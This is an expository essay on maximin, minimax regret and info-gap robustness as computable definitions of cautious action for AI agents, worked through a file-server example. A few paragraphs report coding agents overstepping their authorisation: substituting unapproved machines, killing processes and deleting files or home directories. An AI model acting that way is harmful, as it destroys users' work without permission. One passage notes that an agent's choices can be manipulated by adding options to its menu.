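# Info-Gap Robustness, Minimax Regret and Robust Decision Making as Definitions of Conservative Action for AI Agents

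## Acting on a model that may be wrong: the problem and a worked example

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions whose results it cannot predict with certainty. The standard answer is to maximise expected payoff. For each action, the agent assigns a probability to each possible result, multiplies it by the result's value, and adds up the products. It then takes the action with the highest sum. If the probabilities are guesses, or if the agent's model of what its actions do is wrong, it can carry out every step correctly and still cause serious damage. An agent acts conservatively when it chooses an action to limit the damage if its model is wrong. Most people would recognise examples of conservative action, but a software agent needs a definition it can compute.

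Human planners faced the same difficulty earlier. In *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) write that decision makers have had good reason to lose confidence in their ability to foresee technological, economic and social change. Three methods developed for these planners are candidate definitions of conservative action for AI agents. Info-gap robustness is how far the truth can be from the agent's estimate, in any direction, before an action's payoff could stop being good enough. Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available in each future considered, and selects the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Robust decision making (RDM), a procedure from the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, tests strategies over many simulated futures, finds the conditions under which they fail, and revises them.

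### A server-maintenance agent

Suppose an agent looks after a company's file server, and a scanning tool has flagged a batch of files as unused. The agent can delete the files, move them to archive storage, or leave them alone and ask their owner. How well each action turns out depends on one unknown, the share u of the flagged files that somebody needs. The agent's best guess of u, written û, is 0.02.

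| Action | Payoff | u = 0 | u = 0.02 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 100 − 1000u | 100 | 80 | 0 | −400 | −900 |
| Archive | 60 − 100u | 60 | 58 | 50 | 10 | −40 |
| Wait and ask | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The units are arbitrary. Deleting frees the most space, but each needed file it removes lowers the payoff sharply. Archiving frees less, but people can get their files back, though this takes some time. Waiting has the same small payoff whatever u is, which makes it a safe default. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) describes "safe" actions as those that give up peak performance for a payoff the agent can count on in every state compatible with what it has observed. The flat payoff of 10 is a simplification, since a real answer from the owner would reveal u and let the agent choose again.

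An agent that acts on its estimate puts 0.02 into each formula and gets 80 for Delete, 58 for Archive and 10 for waiting, so it deletes.

The expected payoff of an action is the sum over all u of p(u) times the payoff at u, where p(u) is the probability of each share. Each payoff in the table is a straight line in u, so the expected payoff depends only on the mean of u, and any distribution with mean 0.02 yields 80, 58 and 10. One such distribution puts u at exactly 0.02 every time. Another gives a 98 per cent chance that nobody needs any of the files, in which case deleting yields 100, and a 2 per cent chance that somebody needs all of them, in which case deleting yields −900. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only the average payoff, treats the two distributions the same.

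### How the calculation goes wrong

A small error in the estimate can make Delete the wrong choice. Delete and Archive tie where 100 − 1000u equals 60 − 100u, at a share of about 0.044. Above 0.09, Delete is worse than waiting and becomes the worst of the three actions, so an estimate that is off by seven percentage points can turn the best choice into the worst. Archive tolerates much larger errors, because it stays better than waiting until half the files turn out to be needed.

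The agent could add the chance of error to the probabilities, but it would then have to estimate that chance. Let q be the probability that the scanning tool misread the access logs, in which case half of the flagged files are needed; otherwise the share is 0.02 as before. With q at 1 per cent, the mean of u is 0.0248 and Delete still scores higher, by 75.2 to 57.5. With q at 10 per cent, the mean is 0.068 and Archive scores higher, by 53.2 to 32. Archive overtakes Delete when q is just above 5 per cent. So the agent has to know whether its tool fails in this way once in a hundred runs or once in ten, and if it has never seen the failure happen, it has little evidence for either rate.

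Simeone shows that an agent may safely act on its predictions as if they were the truth if its predictor is calibrated. This means that among all the cases in which the predictor gives a particular distribution over outcomes, the outcomes occur with the frequencies in that distribution. The agent's expected payoffs are then right on average, and no other policy that relies on the same predictor does better. But Simeone points out that a predictor that ignores every observation and always reports the overall frequency is calibrated too. The agent's 2 per cent could be a correct average over a thousand servers while the true share on this one, which holds the payroll records, is 40 per cent, in which case deleting would cost 300. Calibration on past cases also gives no assurance about a new kind of server.

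Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003), in *Defining Uncertainty*, make the corresponding point about computer models in policy analysis. Analysts who consider only statistical error assume, usually without saying so, that the model's relationships are roughly right and that its data represent the circumstances in which they will use it. Walker and colleagues argue that where either assumption fails, deeper kinds of uncertainty deserve more attention than statistical error.

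OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a real case in which a user authorised a coding agent to delete three remote virtual machines. The agent could not find machines with those names where it looked, so it picked three others without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. OpenAI attributes this type of behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed, so the case concerns permission as well as prediction.

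A second case from the same model is closer to a pure error about consequences. Willison (2026) reproduces an explanation by Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI for a handful of reports of unexpectedly deleted files. Most commonly, the agent was running with full access and no sandbox, tried to point the system variable for the user's home directory to a temporary folder, and then deleted the home directory by mistake. A better estimate of the temporary files' value would not have helped, because the command deleted other files.

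The evidence for a third case is thinner. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* relayed a developer's claim that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, gives the cause. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another, so a deletion that follows it can reach files outside the folder the agent meant to clear.

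Such events are uncommon. OpenAI calls the absolute rates for GPT-5.6 low, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Because such events are rare, an agent has few examples from which to learn the probability of a disaster, which is the number the expected-payoff calculation depends on most.

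### Risk, ambiguity, deep uncertainty and unawareness

The errors above differ in how much the agent knows about its own ignorance. In their classic 1957 division, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa distinguished decisions under certainty, where the outcomes are known; under risk, where the outcomes have known probabilities; and under uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful. Walker and colleagues replaced these three categories with a scale that runs from determinism, an ideal in which everything is known, through statistical uncertainty, scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance to total ignorance.

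Statistical uncertainty corresponds to risk. The server agent faces it if records of many earlier clean-ups on the same kind of machine show how often the flagged files turned out to matter. Under scenario uncertainty, the agent can describe what might happen but does not understand the mechanisms well enough to give any outcome a probability. For example, it may know that the scanning tool misses jobs that run once a year and backups opened only in emergencies, but not how many of either the server holds. Under recognised ignorance, the agent has only a weak basis even for describing such scenarios. Under total ignorance, it is unaware of its own ignorance.

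Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, observe that two other terms used by philosophers and economists do not fit neatly on the scale. Ambiguity means that the evidence does not single out one probability distribution. An agent might have records from several kinds of server, on which the average share of needed files ranged from 1 to 10 per cent. If it cannot tell which kind it is dealing with, it faces ambiguity, because deleting is best at 1 per cent and archiving is best at 10 per cent. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a new level between statistical and scenario uncertainty, in which the agent can construct imprecise probabilities but not precise ones. Unawareness means that the agent has failed to conceive of some relevant state, action or outcome. For example, the flagged folder might be a link to another machine's live data, and the payoff table has no column for that possibility.

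Deep uncertainty covers the lower part of the scale. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), in *Deep uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry that Mogensen and Thorstad quote, define it as a situation in which either one can list several plausible possibilities but cannot rank them by likelihood, or "what is known is only that we do not know". From here on, the term usually refers to the first case, which is the one formal rules can work with. The agent can list possible futures or models but has no defensible probabilities for them. These rules give no direct protection against possibilities missing from the list.

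Walker and colleagues draw two other distinctions that matter for an agent deciding what to do about its ignorance. The first concerns the location of the uncertainty, which can be in the model's boundaries, structure, input data or parameters. An agent can be sure of its parameters and badly mistaken about structure. In the server example, the share u is a parameter, while whether the delete command touches only the flagged folder is a question of structure. The second distinction is between ignorance that more research can reduce and variability that belongs to the system itself. Asking the owner can help only with such ignorance. It makes sense in the server example, where somebody already knows which files matter, but it would do little for an agent trying to predict next month's traffic.

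Walker and colleagues also hold that the approach to planning should match the level of uncertainty, and they illustrate this with an example from Schlesinger, an earlier writer on planning. Captain Cook could chart a voyage round the world years in advance. Lewis and Clark, crossing the unexplored west of North America, knew they would meet forks in the road, but not where or what kind. For the second kind of situation, they recommend a plan that succeeds in a variety of circumstances or one that is easy to change on the way.

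### What a rule for caution has to specify

An agent needs four things to turn "be careful" into something it can compute. The first is an uncertainty set, which contains every future the agent treats as possible. For the server, this might be every share from 0 to 1, or only shares up to 0.1. The second is a measure of loss, which may be the raw payoff or a shortfall from a reference point. The third is the reference point that a shortfall requires, which can be the payoff of the best action in hindsight, a fixed requirement, or the result of doing nothing. The fourth is a choice rule that uses these numbers to select one action.

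The three candidates differ in what they compare an action with and in how much they require to be specified in advance. Minimax regret compares an action in each future with the action that would have been best in that future. Info-gap robustness uses two fixed reference points, the estimate and the requirement, and does not need the size of the uncertainty set in advance. In RDM, analysts and their clients develop much of the specification along the way, as they look at where a strategy fails and decide whether they can accept those failures.

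That last feature matters more when the user is a machine. Mogensen and Thorstad remark that the tools for deep uncertainty are mainly procedures for framing and exploring a decision, and that their proponents sometimes seem reluctant to say how one should finally choose. This is not a serious defect for a water board, because its members will make the final choice at a meeting. A server agent acting at three in the morning has nobody to consult. Unless its designers have specified the requirement, the set of futures and the final choice rule beforehand, the agent has to make them up.

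### Maximin and the usual objection to it

The oldest formal rule for caution is maximin, which decision theorists associate with the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. For each action a, the agent finds the lowest payoff over all s in the uncertainty set S, then chooses the action whose lowest payoff is highest. The rule uses the payoff itself as the measure of loss and needs no reference point or probabilities.

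When the set includes every share from 0 to 1, the worst outcomes occur at u = 1. The worst case is −900 for Delete, −40 for Archive, and 10 for Wait and ask. Maximin therefore selects Wait and ask, whereas Delete was the best choice under the estimate. In return, the agent is guaranteed at least 10 if the truth lies in the set.

How informative the guarantee is depends on the set. If the agent can rule out shares above 0.1, the worst cases become 0, 50 and 10, and maximin selects Archive. If it can rule out shares above 0.04, they become 60, 56 and 10, and maximin selects Delete. All the caution in these results comes from the choice of set, and maximin does not specify how to make that choice.

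When probabilities are available, Simeone shows a principled way to choose the set. Suppose a set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Whenever it does, the maximin action yields at least its worst-case value over the set, so the action has at least a 95 per cent chance of yielding that much. If shares up to 0.1 form such a set, archiving has at least a 95 per cent chance of yielding 50 or more. Simeone also proves the stronger result that, for an agent that wants the highest payoff it can secure with a given probability, maximin over the best-chosen set does as well as using the full distribution.

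This result makes maximin look less extreme than its reputation, but it has two limits for a cautious agent. First, the guarantee does not bound the loss outside the set. In the earlier case, with a 98 per cent chance that no file is needed and a 2 per cent chance that all are, the single point u = 0 is already a 95 per cent set. Maximin over that set selects Delete, which loses 900 if all the files are needed. Second, coverage is a claim about probability. An agent can build sets with average coverage from past data, using a technique called conformal prediction, when the past cases resemble the new one. Under deep uncertainty the agent cannot defend that assumption, and making the set wide looks like the safe response.

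With a wide set, the standard objection that maximin uses only an action's worst case applies in full. The rule ignores the fact that archiving beats waiting at every share below one half and leads by 48 points at the estimate. Even if archiving had a payoff of a million at every share short of 1, maximin would still select Wait, because archiving's worst case of −40 is less than 10. It would also select Wait if waiting lost the company 39 for certain, even though archiving gains 58 on the agent's best guess and does worse than that loss only when nearly every flagged file is needed.

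Almost any useful action on a real server has some conceivable outcome worse than the safe default of asking first, so an agent that applies maximin to a broad set of futures will ask about everything. Its owner will then either switch it off or narrow the set until it stops asking. This objection is weaker for Delete, where avoiding a possible loss of 900 may well justify giving up 80. It is stronger for Archive, which maximin rejects just as firmly for a possible loss of 40, although archiving would do well in most of the futures that worry the agent.

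## Minimax regret: definition, axioms and counterexamples

Maximin rejects archiving because of one bad future and takes no account of what the agent gives up elsewhere by waiting. Regret is a measure of loss that does. In a given future, the regret of an action is the payoff of the best available action minus the payoff of the action taken. Write w(a, s) for the payoff of action a in future s, and M for the menu, which is the list of available actions. Then

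regret(a, s) = [max over b in M of w(b, s)] − w(a, s).

For each action, the agent finds the largest regret over all s in the uncertainty set S. The minimax regret rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities and no fixed standard of what is good enough.

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 in a review of a book by Wald. He objected to the pessimism of looking only at worst cases, as Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage calls regret "loss" because the word "regret" is emotionally charged and wrongly suggests that the agent must later find out what it missed.

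In the server example, the regrets are as follows.

| Action | u = 0 | u = 0.02 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 50 | 410 | 910 | 910 |
| Archive | 40 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Wait and ask | 90 | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The payoffs are linear in u, so the largest regret always falls at one end of the range. Minimax regret selects archiving, whereas maximin selected waiting. Whatever the true share, an agent that archives gets at most 50 less than it could have with perfect knowledge. This guarantee is relative to the best achievable payoff, so the company still loses 40 by archiving if somebody needs every file.

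The minimax regret choice also depends less than the maximin choice on how far the uncertainty set extends. If the set runs from 0 to some upper limit, the maximin choice is to delete for limits up to about 0.044, archive for limits from there to 0.5, and wait for higher limits. The minimax regret choice is to delete for limits below about 0.089 and archive for limits from there to 1. Minimax regret is therefore less cautious for limits between 0.044 and 0.089, where its choice is to delete and the maximin choice is to archive.

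Savage's main argument against maximin concerns evidence. A person has a ladder that may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 either way, while using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it is defective. Suppose a free test passes every sound ladder and 5 per cent of defective ones, and following the test means using the old ladder if it passes and buying a new one if it fails. If the ladder is defective, following the test has an expected payoff of −1.45, which is worse than the −1 from buying a new one, so a person using maximin buys a new ladder whatever the test shows. The largest regret is 2 for buying a new ladder and only 0.45 for following the test, so a person using minimax regret follows the test. Maximin can therefore lead an agent to ignore a good but imperfect test, which is a serious fault in an agent that is supposed to check before it acts.

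In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) compared minimising the worst cost with minimising the largest regret. They used random problems with two equally likely futures and three possible decisions, and drew every cost independently between 0 and 1. Minimising the largest regret gave an average cost of 0.3286, only about 4 per cent lower than the 0.3429 from minimising the worst cost.

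### What each rule gives up

Decision theorists also compare rules by axioms, which are conditions on how choices in different problems should relate to each other. Small changes to the server problem show where the rules differ.

Suppose an insurer pays the company 100u whatever the agent does. Archive then yields 60 in every future, while the worst cases of Delete and Wait are −800 and 10. Maximin therefore selects Archive instead of Wait, although the choice does not affect the payment. The regrets stay the same, because in each future the payment adds the same amount to every action's payoff. In a practical example from Anderson and Zachary, a British planner who chose electricity capacity by its worst total cost would be strongly influenced by the cost of hydrogen infrastructure, which the decision does not affect and which is hard to estimate.

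An agent could instead give every listed future the same probability and maximise expected payoff. With the five shares in the table, the mean of u is 0.324 and the agent archives. If it lists u = 1 three times, because any of three departments might need everything, the mean rises to 0.517 and it waits. Repeating a future in this way does not change the choice under maximin or minimax regret.

A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an action can change the agent's choice among the old ones, even if the agent never takes the new one. A rule that avoids this satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

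| Change to the problem | Equal probabilities | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same sum to every action in one future | No effect | Can change the choice | No effect |
| List one future several times | Can change the choice | No effect | No effect |
| Add an action the agent does not take | No effect | No effect | Can change the choice |

John Milnor's *Games Against Nature*, a 1951 RAND memorandum published in 1954, began this kind of comparison. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) restates its results for maximin and minimax regret. Both rules rank actions completely and consistently within a menu, and both rank an action higher if it is better in every future. Relabelling or duplicating futures does not change their rankings, small changes in payoffs do not cause abrupt changes, and randomising between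 two equally good actions is never ranked below choosing either one. Among rules with these properties, maximin is the only one that satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) together with a weak condition that a risk the agent cannot avoid should not affect its choice if that risk is the same in every future. Minimax regret is the only one that satisfies a stronger version of this condition, in which the unavoidable risk may differ between futures, together with a weakened form of IIA. The proof requires that the ranges of possible payoffs in different futures overlap.

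No rule with the shared properties can therefore satisfy both strong conditions, since it would have to be both maximin and minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary prove a related limit on rules that minimise a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets. With at least three options, any such rule that satisfies IIA amounts to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. An agent that judges actions by regret can therefore avoid menu effects only by acting as if it had probabilities that it cannot defend under deep uncertainty.

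Ignoring labels, one of the shared properties, also has a drawback, because it means treating no future as likelier than another. Savage's example, from the 1950s, is an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. An agent that uses minimax regret and may randomise would toss a fair coin to decide whether to take the bet, although almost anyone at the time would have bet against obsolescence. In the server example, the estimate of 0.02 likewise affects the rule only through the choice of set.

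Later versions of minimax regret take some evidence into account. Hayashi (2008), in *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence*, gave axioms for an agent driven by anticipated regret. In one special case, the agent considers a set of probability distributions, calculates each action's expected regret under every distribution, and judges the action by the highest. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, unified several such models. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adds conditions to Stoye's axioms to cover an agent that must stay consistent as it receives information.

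*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) also gives each distribution a weight that changes with the evidence. In its example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes has fallen down some stairs and broken either one or ten of them. Continuing has a utility of 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back has a utility of 0 in both cases, and checking first has a utility of 5,001 or −4,999. The maximum regret is 10,000 for continuing or going back and 4,999 for checking, so the robot checks. If a passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The maximum weighted regret of continuing drops to about 3,900, below the 4,999 for checking, so the robot continues.

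### Menu dependence in numbers

Suppose the server agent has a fourth action, restoring an old backup, with a payoff of −900 + 1000u. Restoring is the best action only when somebody needs more than 91 per cent of the flagged files, and its maximum regret is 1,000, so the agent never chooses it. But its payoff of 100 at u = 1 raises the regret of archiving there from 50 to 140. Waiting now has the smallest maximum regret, 90, so the agent waits instead of archiving.

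The earlier result also depended on which actions were available. If the agent's designers forbid deletion, leaving only Archive and Wait, the two tie at 50. Archive won before because Delete would have scored 100 if nobody needed the files, which increased the regret of waiting in that case. Banning an action the agent would not have taken therefore removes its reason to prefer archiving.

Adding a reckless option can do more harm. Suppose the agent could also wipe the whole disk and hand it to another team, for a payoff of 1010 − 2000u.

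| Menu | Delete | Archive | Wait | Added action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive and Wait only | – | 50 | 50 | – | Tie |
| Original three | 910 | 50 | 90 | – | Archive |
| Original three and Restore | 1,000 | 140 | 90 | 1,000 | Wait |
| Original three and Wipe | 910 | 950 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Delete |

The numbers are each action's largest regret. The agent refuses to wipe the disk, but the possibility of gaining 1,010 by doing so raises the regret of archiving and waiting enough that the agent deletes the files. Halpern and Leung's robot shows the same effect. Adding an action with twice the gains and losses of continuing makes the robot switch from checking the cakes to continuing without a check.

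Anderson and Zachary generalize this by proving that if an option is strictly cheaper than all the others in at least one scenario, adding another option with suitable costs can make it the minimax regret choice. They raise this as a practical worry because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret analysis, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide which network reinforcements to begin each year, and firms that submit projects could try to exploit it. A software agent could be manipulated in the same way if other people or programs can add to its list of possible actions.

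Minimax regret can also give different answers depending on whether an agent makes decisions together or one at a time. In another of Anderson and Zachary's examples, each of two identical projects costs 3 in scenario A, while failing to carry it out costs 4 in scenario B. Considered alone, each project should go ahead. Considered together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing one, so the planner carries out only one. Pairwise comparisons can even form a cycle, with y preferred to x, z to y and x to z.

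### Replies from those who accept it

Savage discusses the statistician Herman Chernoff's objection and compares the behaviour to a customer telling a butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck rather than a chicken. Savage grants that it would be absurd to call the selected action the best, but says nobody claimed it was. He treats minimax regret as a rule of thumb for cases where the agent cannot work out what is best, and says a consistent notion of "best" would practically amount to having the missing probabilities. He adds that menu dependence looks natural in a group. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well compromise on duck when it hears that goose is also available.

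The committee argument works better for a public body than for a single agent. If the uncertainty set stands for the opinions of several people, a new option can change what each of them would give up, and therefore the fair compromise. The server agent has one owner, and it is harder to see why that owner should want the agent's view of archiving to depend on a backup the agent will not restore.

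There are also limits on how a new action can change the choice. Under the weakened form of IIA, a new action has no effect if, in every future, some existing action is at least as good. A backup with a payoff of −900 + 900u would never be the best action, so adding it would change nothing. Gulko and Leung (2015) point out in *Maximin Safety* that people often violate even this weaker condition. In an experiment they cite, 36 per cent of participants chose a good pen over $6 in cash, but 46 per cent did so when the experimenters added an inferior pen. Such a decoy cannot change the choice of an agent that minimises its largest regret. Manipulating that agent would require an option that is better than every existing one in at least one future, such as the disk wipe.

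Stoye uses failures of IIA to identify when a decision maker perceives ambiguity. An agent with one probability distribution has no menu effects when it minimises expected regret, because this is equivalent to maximising expected payoff. On this view, menu dependence is a sign that the agent does not know the probabilities, and its absence would mean that the agent was acting on confidence it did not have. This explanation does not make the manipulation harmless. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, asks how far such an agent can stay consistent over time, which matters for agents that plan several steps ahead.

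### Manski's case for the rule

The economist Charles Manski defends minimax regret by its consequences rather than by axioms. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026) starts from what economists call partial identification. Data and believable assumptions often narrow an unknown quantity only to a range, and more data of the same kind will not narrow it further.

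Suppose, for example, that the server's logs cover 70 per cent of the flagged files, and somebody needs 2 per cent of those. Nothing is known about the rest, so the share u lies between 0.014, if nobody needs any of the unrecorded files, and 0.314, if somebody needs all of them. An agent that assumes the unrecorded files are like the recorded ones puts u at 0.02 and deletes. Over the whole range, the largest regrets are about 243 for Delete, 27 for Archive and 76 for Wait, so an agent using minimax regret archives. It would also archive under maximin, so the protection comes from considering the whole range rather than from choosing between the two rules. Partial identification still partly answers the question of where the uncertainty set should come from, which maximin left open.

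Maximin and minimax regret differ in Manski's example of a planner choosing between two treatments whose average results are known only within bounds. If treatment A saves between 40 and 50 per cent of patients and treatment B saves between 30 and 80 per cent, maximin selects A because its lower bound is higher. But A could do up to 40 percentage points worse than B, while B could do at most 20 points worse than A, so minimax regret selects B. Manski prefers minimax regret because maximin considers only the worst outcome of each action, whereas maximum regret measures how much worse the decision can be because the planner does not know the truth.

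If the planner can divide the patients, minimax regret gives B to two thirds of them and A to the rest, which cuts the largest regret to about 13 points. Maximin still gives everyone A. The server agent could similarly cut its largest regret from 50 to 45 by archiving nine tenths of the files and leaving a representative tenth alone.

Dominitz and Manski argue that there is commonly little basis for choosing a subjective prior, a probability distribution based on the decision maker's personal judgement, so the exact answer it produces is an example of what Manski calls "incredible certitude". Manski recommends working with every credible model instead. He and two colleagues have applied minimax regret to climate policy in this way, treating each of several climate models as possibly correct, so the decision maker does not need to decide which one to trust.

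Manski also prefers regret to the usual statistical tests in medicine. By convention, such a test allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting one, regardless of how much worse off each mistake would leave patients. For a choice between two treatments based on sample data, regret equals the probability of choosing the wrong one multiplied by the resulting loss, whichever kind of mistake it is.

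These arguments support minimax regret as a sensible rule, and Manski claims no more than that. He says that when no action is best in every future, a choice can be reasonable but not optimal. Dominitz and Manski add that decision theory does not rank minimax regret as more intelligent than maximin or expected payoff. In their view, intelligence lies in specifying a realistic set of futures, which has to be done before the rule is applied.

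### When a forgone gain counts as damage

Treating both mistakes alike makes sense for a doctor, since a patient can die from the wrong treatment or from the lack of the right one. It is less suitable for an agent whose owner mainly wants it not to break things. Suppose the disk space becomes more valuable, so that deleting is now worth 1100 − 2000u. Its worst case is still −900, and the values of the other two actions are unchanged. If nobody needs the files, archiving is worth 1,040 less than deleting, and waiting is worth 1,090 less. If somebody needs all of them, deleting is worth 910 less than waiting. These differences are the largest regrets for the three actions, and the one for deleting is the smallest, so the agent deletes the files.

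Maximin would still select waiting. The possible gain has grown, but the possible damage is the same and the agent has learned nothing new about the files. Suppose payoffs are linear in u, and let G be the gain from deleting when nobody needs the files and D the damage when somebody needs them all. For any sizeable D, minimax regret prefers Delete to Archive when G exceeds D + 70. A large enough possible gain therefore outweighs any possible damage, even with no evidence that the gain is likely.

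This is a decisive objection to using minimax regret alone as a definition of conservative action. Anderson and Zachary call minimax rules inherently conservative because they concentrate on the worst outcome, but under minimax regret the worst outcome may be a missed opportunity. A designer can give damage more weight in the payoffs. In this example, multiplying losses by 1.15 is enough to make the agent choose archiving again, but a larger prize would reverse that choice. Measuring harm against the result of doing nothing would instead change the reference point.

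Savage's defence of the rule would not cover this case. Savage imagines answering somebody who has a tip that another action is better by saying that the minimax regret choice can lose only a little, while the other action might lose many times as much. Savage therefore found the rule acceptable, roughly, when its largest regret is small compared with what other serious candidates risk, leaving aside futures that are almost incredible. The original server problem comes close to meeting this condition, since the largest regret is 50 for Archive and 910 for Delete. With the larger prize, the agent accepts a possible regret of 910 to avoid one of 1,040. The agent could check Savage's condition before acting, and refer the decision to its owner when even the lowest maximum regret is high.

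## Info-gap robustness: how far the estimate can be wrong

Maximin and minimax regret start from an uncertainty set of fixed size, whereas in info-gap theory the decision maker chooses a payoff that would be good enough and calculates how large the set can be before an action might fall short of it. Yakov Ben-Haim, a mechanical engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory, and Marchau and colleagues present it as one of five approaches to planning under deep uncertainty. In *Info-Gap Economics*, Ben-Haim (2008) defines an info-gap as the difference between what a decision maker knows and what it needs to know to make a reliable decision.

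Ben-Haim (2020) introduces the method in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness* with a beam supported at each end. The engineer has an estimate φ of the load per metre, but no reliable limit on how far the real load might differ from it. The beam fails if the bending moment anywhere along it exceeds a critical value M. If the load at each point can be up to h above or below the estimate, the largest possible moment on a beam of length L is (φ + h)L²/8. Setting this equal to M gives h = 8M/L² − φ, the largest load error that the beam is certain to withstand. The engineer can use this number to compare two designs without knowing how large the error is.

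### Nested sets and the definition of robustness

In general, U(h, û) is the set of all values of the unknown within distance h of the estimate û. Ben-Haim calls h the horizon of uncertainty. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate. As h increases, the set keeps all its members and can gain new ones, so the sets are nested around û. The agent does not know which member of a given set is the true value, or how large h must be for the set to contain the true value.

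With w again standing for the payoff, let r_c be the requirement, the lowest payoff that counts as good enough. The robustness of the action is

ĥ(a, r_c) = max { h : [min over u in U(h, û) of w(a, u)] ≥ r_c }.

For each h, the agent finds the action's lowest payoff in the set. The action's robustness is the largest h at which this payoff meets the requirement, or zero if the payoff falls short even at h = 0. The agent then prefers the action with the greatest robustness. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) proposes this policy as a general standard of rational choice.

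The designer has to choose what "distance" means. Three common choices look like this for the server.

| Type of set | Values allowed at horizon h | When it suits the server |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | û − h to û + h | The estimated share could be off by some number of percentage points |
| Fractional error | û − hû to û + hû | The error is likely to be in proportion to the estimate |
| Envelope | û_i − hψ_i to û_i + hψ_i for each folder i | The agent knows more about some folders than others |

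In the envelope set, the designer fixes the weights ψ_i in advance. A folder whose owner has already confirmed its contents could get a weight of zero, and one with no access logs a large weight. Info-gap sets can also extend further in one direction than the other, as in *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks* (Xiong, Boskos and colleagues, 2026), which applies them to electricity networks and makes their growth depend on a confidence level.

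The unknown can also be a whole path over time. In another example from Ben-Haim's notes, a hunter chases prey along a line at a speed equal to q times the gap between them. The hunter expects the prey to run at a speed of 0.1, but its actual speed may differ and may change during the chase. The prey starts 0.2 ahead, and the hunter needs to be within a distance of 1 at time 0.4. The hunter succeeds as long as the prey's speed stays within about 2.5 of the expected value if q = 1, or within about 10 if q = 10.

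### Robustness of the three server actions

For the server, take absolute error as the distance and limit the sets to shares between 0 and 1. Deleting and archiving both do worst at the upper end of the set, where the share is 0.02 + h. The lowest payoff from deleting is therefore 100 − 1000(0.02 + h), or 80 − 1000h. The lowest payoff from archiving is 60 − 100(0.02 + h), or 58 − 100h. Setting each equal to the requirement and solving for h gives

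- Delete: ĥ = (80 − r_c)/1000, or zero if r_c is above 80
- Archive: ĥ = (58 − r_c)/100, or zero if r_c is above 58
- Wait and ask: unlimited if r_c is at most 10, and zero if it is higher.

If the owner needs a payoff of at least 50, the robustness is 0.03 for Delete, 0.08 for Archive and 0 for Wait. Deleting meets this requirement as long as the true share is at most 0.05, and archiving meets it up to 0.10. Waiting never yields 50. The agent archives because that option has the highest robustness.

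| Requirement r_c | Delete | Archive | Wait and ask | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.53 | Unlimited | Wait |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.48 | Unlimited | Wait |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0 | Archive |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0 | Archive |
| 55 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0 | Archive |
| 57 | 0.023 | 0.01 | 0 | Delete |
| 70 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | Delete |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

Plotting an action's robustness against the requirement gives its robustness curve. The curve falls as the requirement rises, because a more demanding requirement leaves less room for error. Its slope shows how much robustness the owner gains by accepting less. Lowering the requirement by one point lets the estimate be wrong by another 0.1 percentage points if the agent deletes, and by another 1 percentage point if it archives.

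Each curve also reaches zero at the action's predicted payoff, which is 80 for Delete and 58 for Archive. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing and uses it to argue against choosing the action with the best predicted payoff. Deleting yields 80 if exactly 2 per cent of the files matter, but less if the true share is even slightly higher. An agent that compares 80 with 58 is therefore comparing payoffs it cannot rely on.

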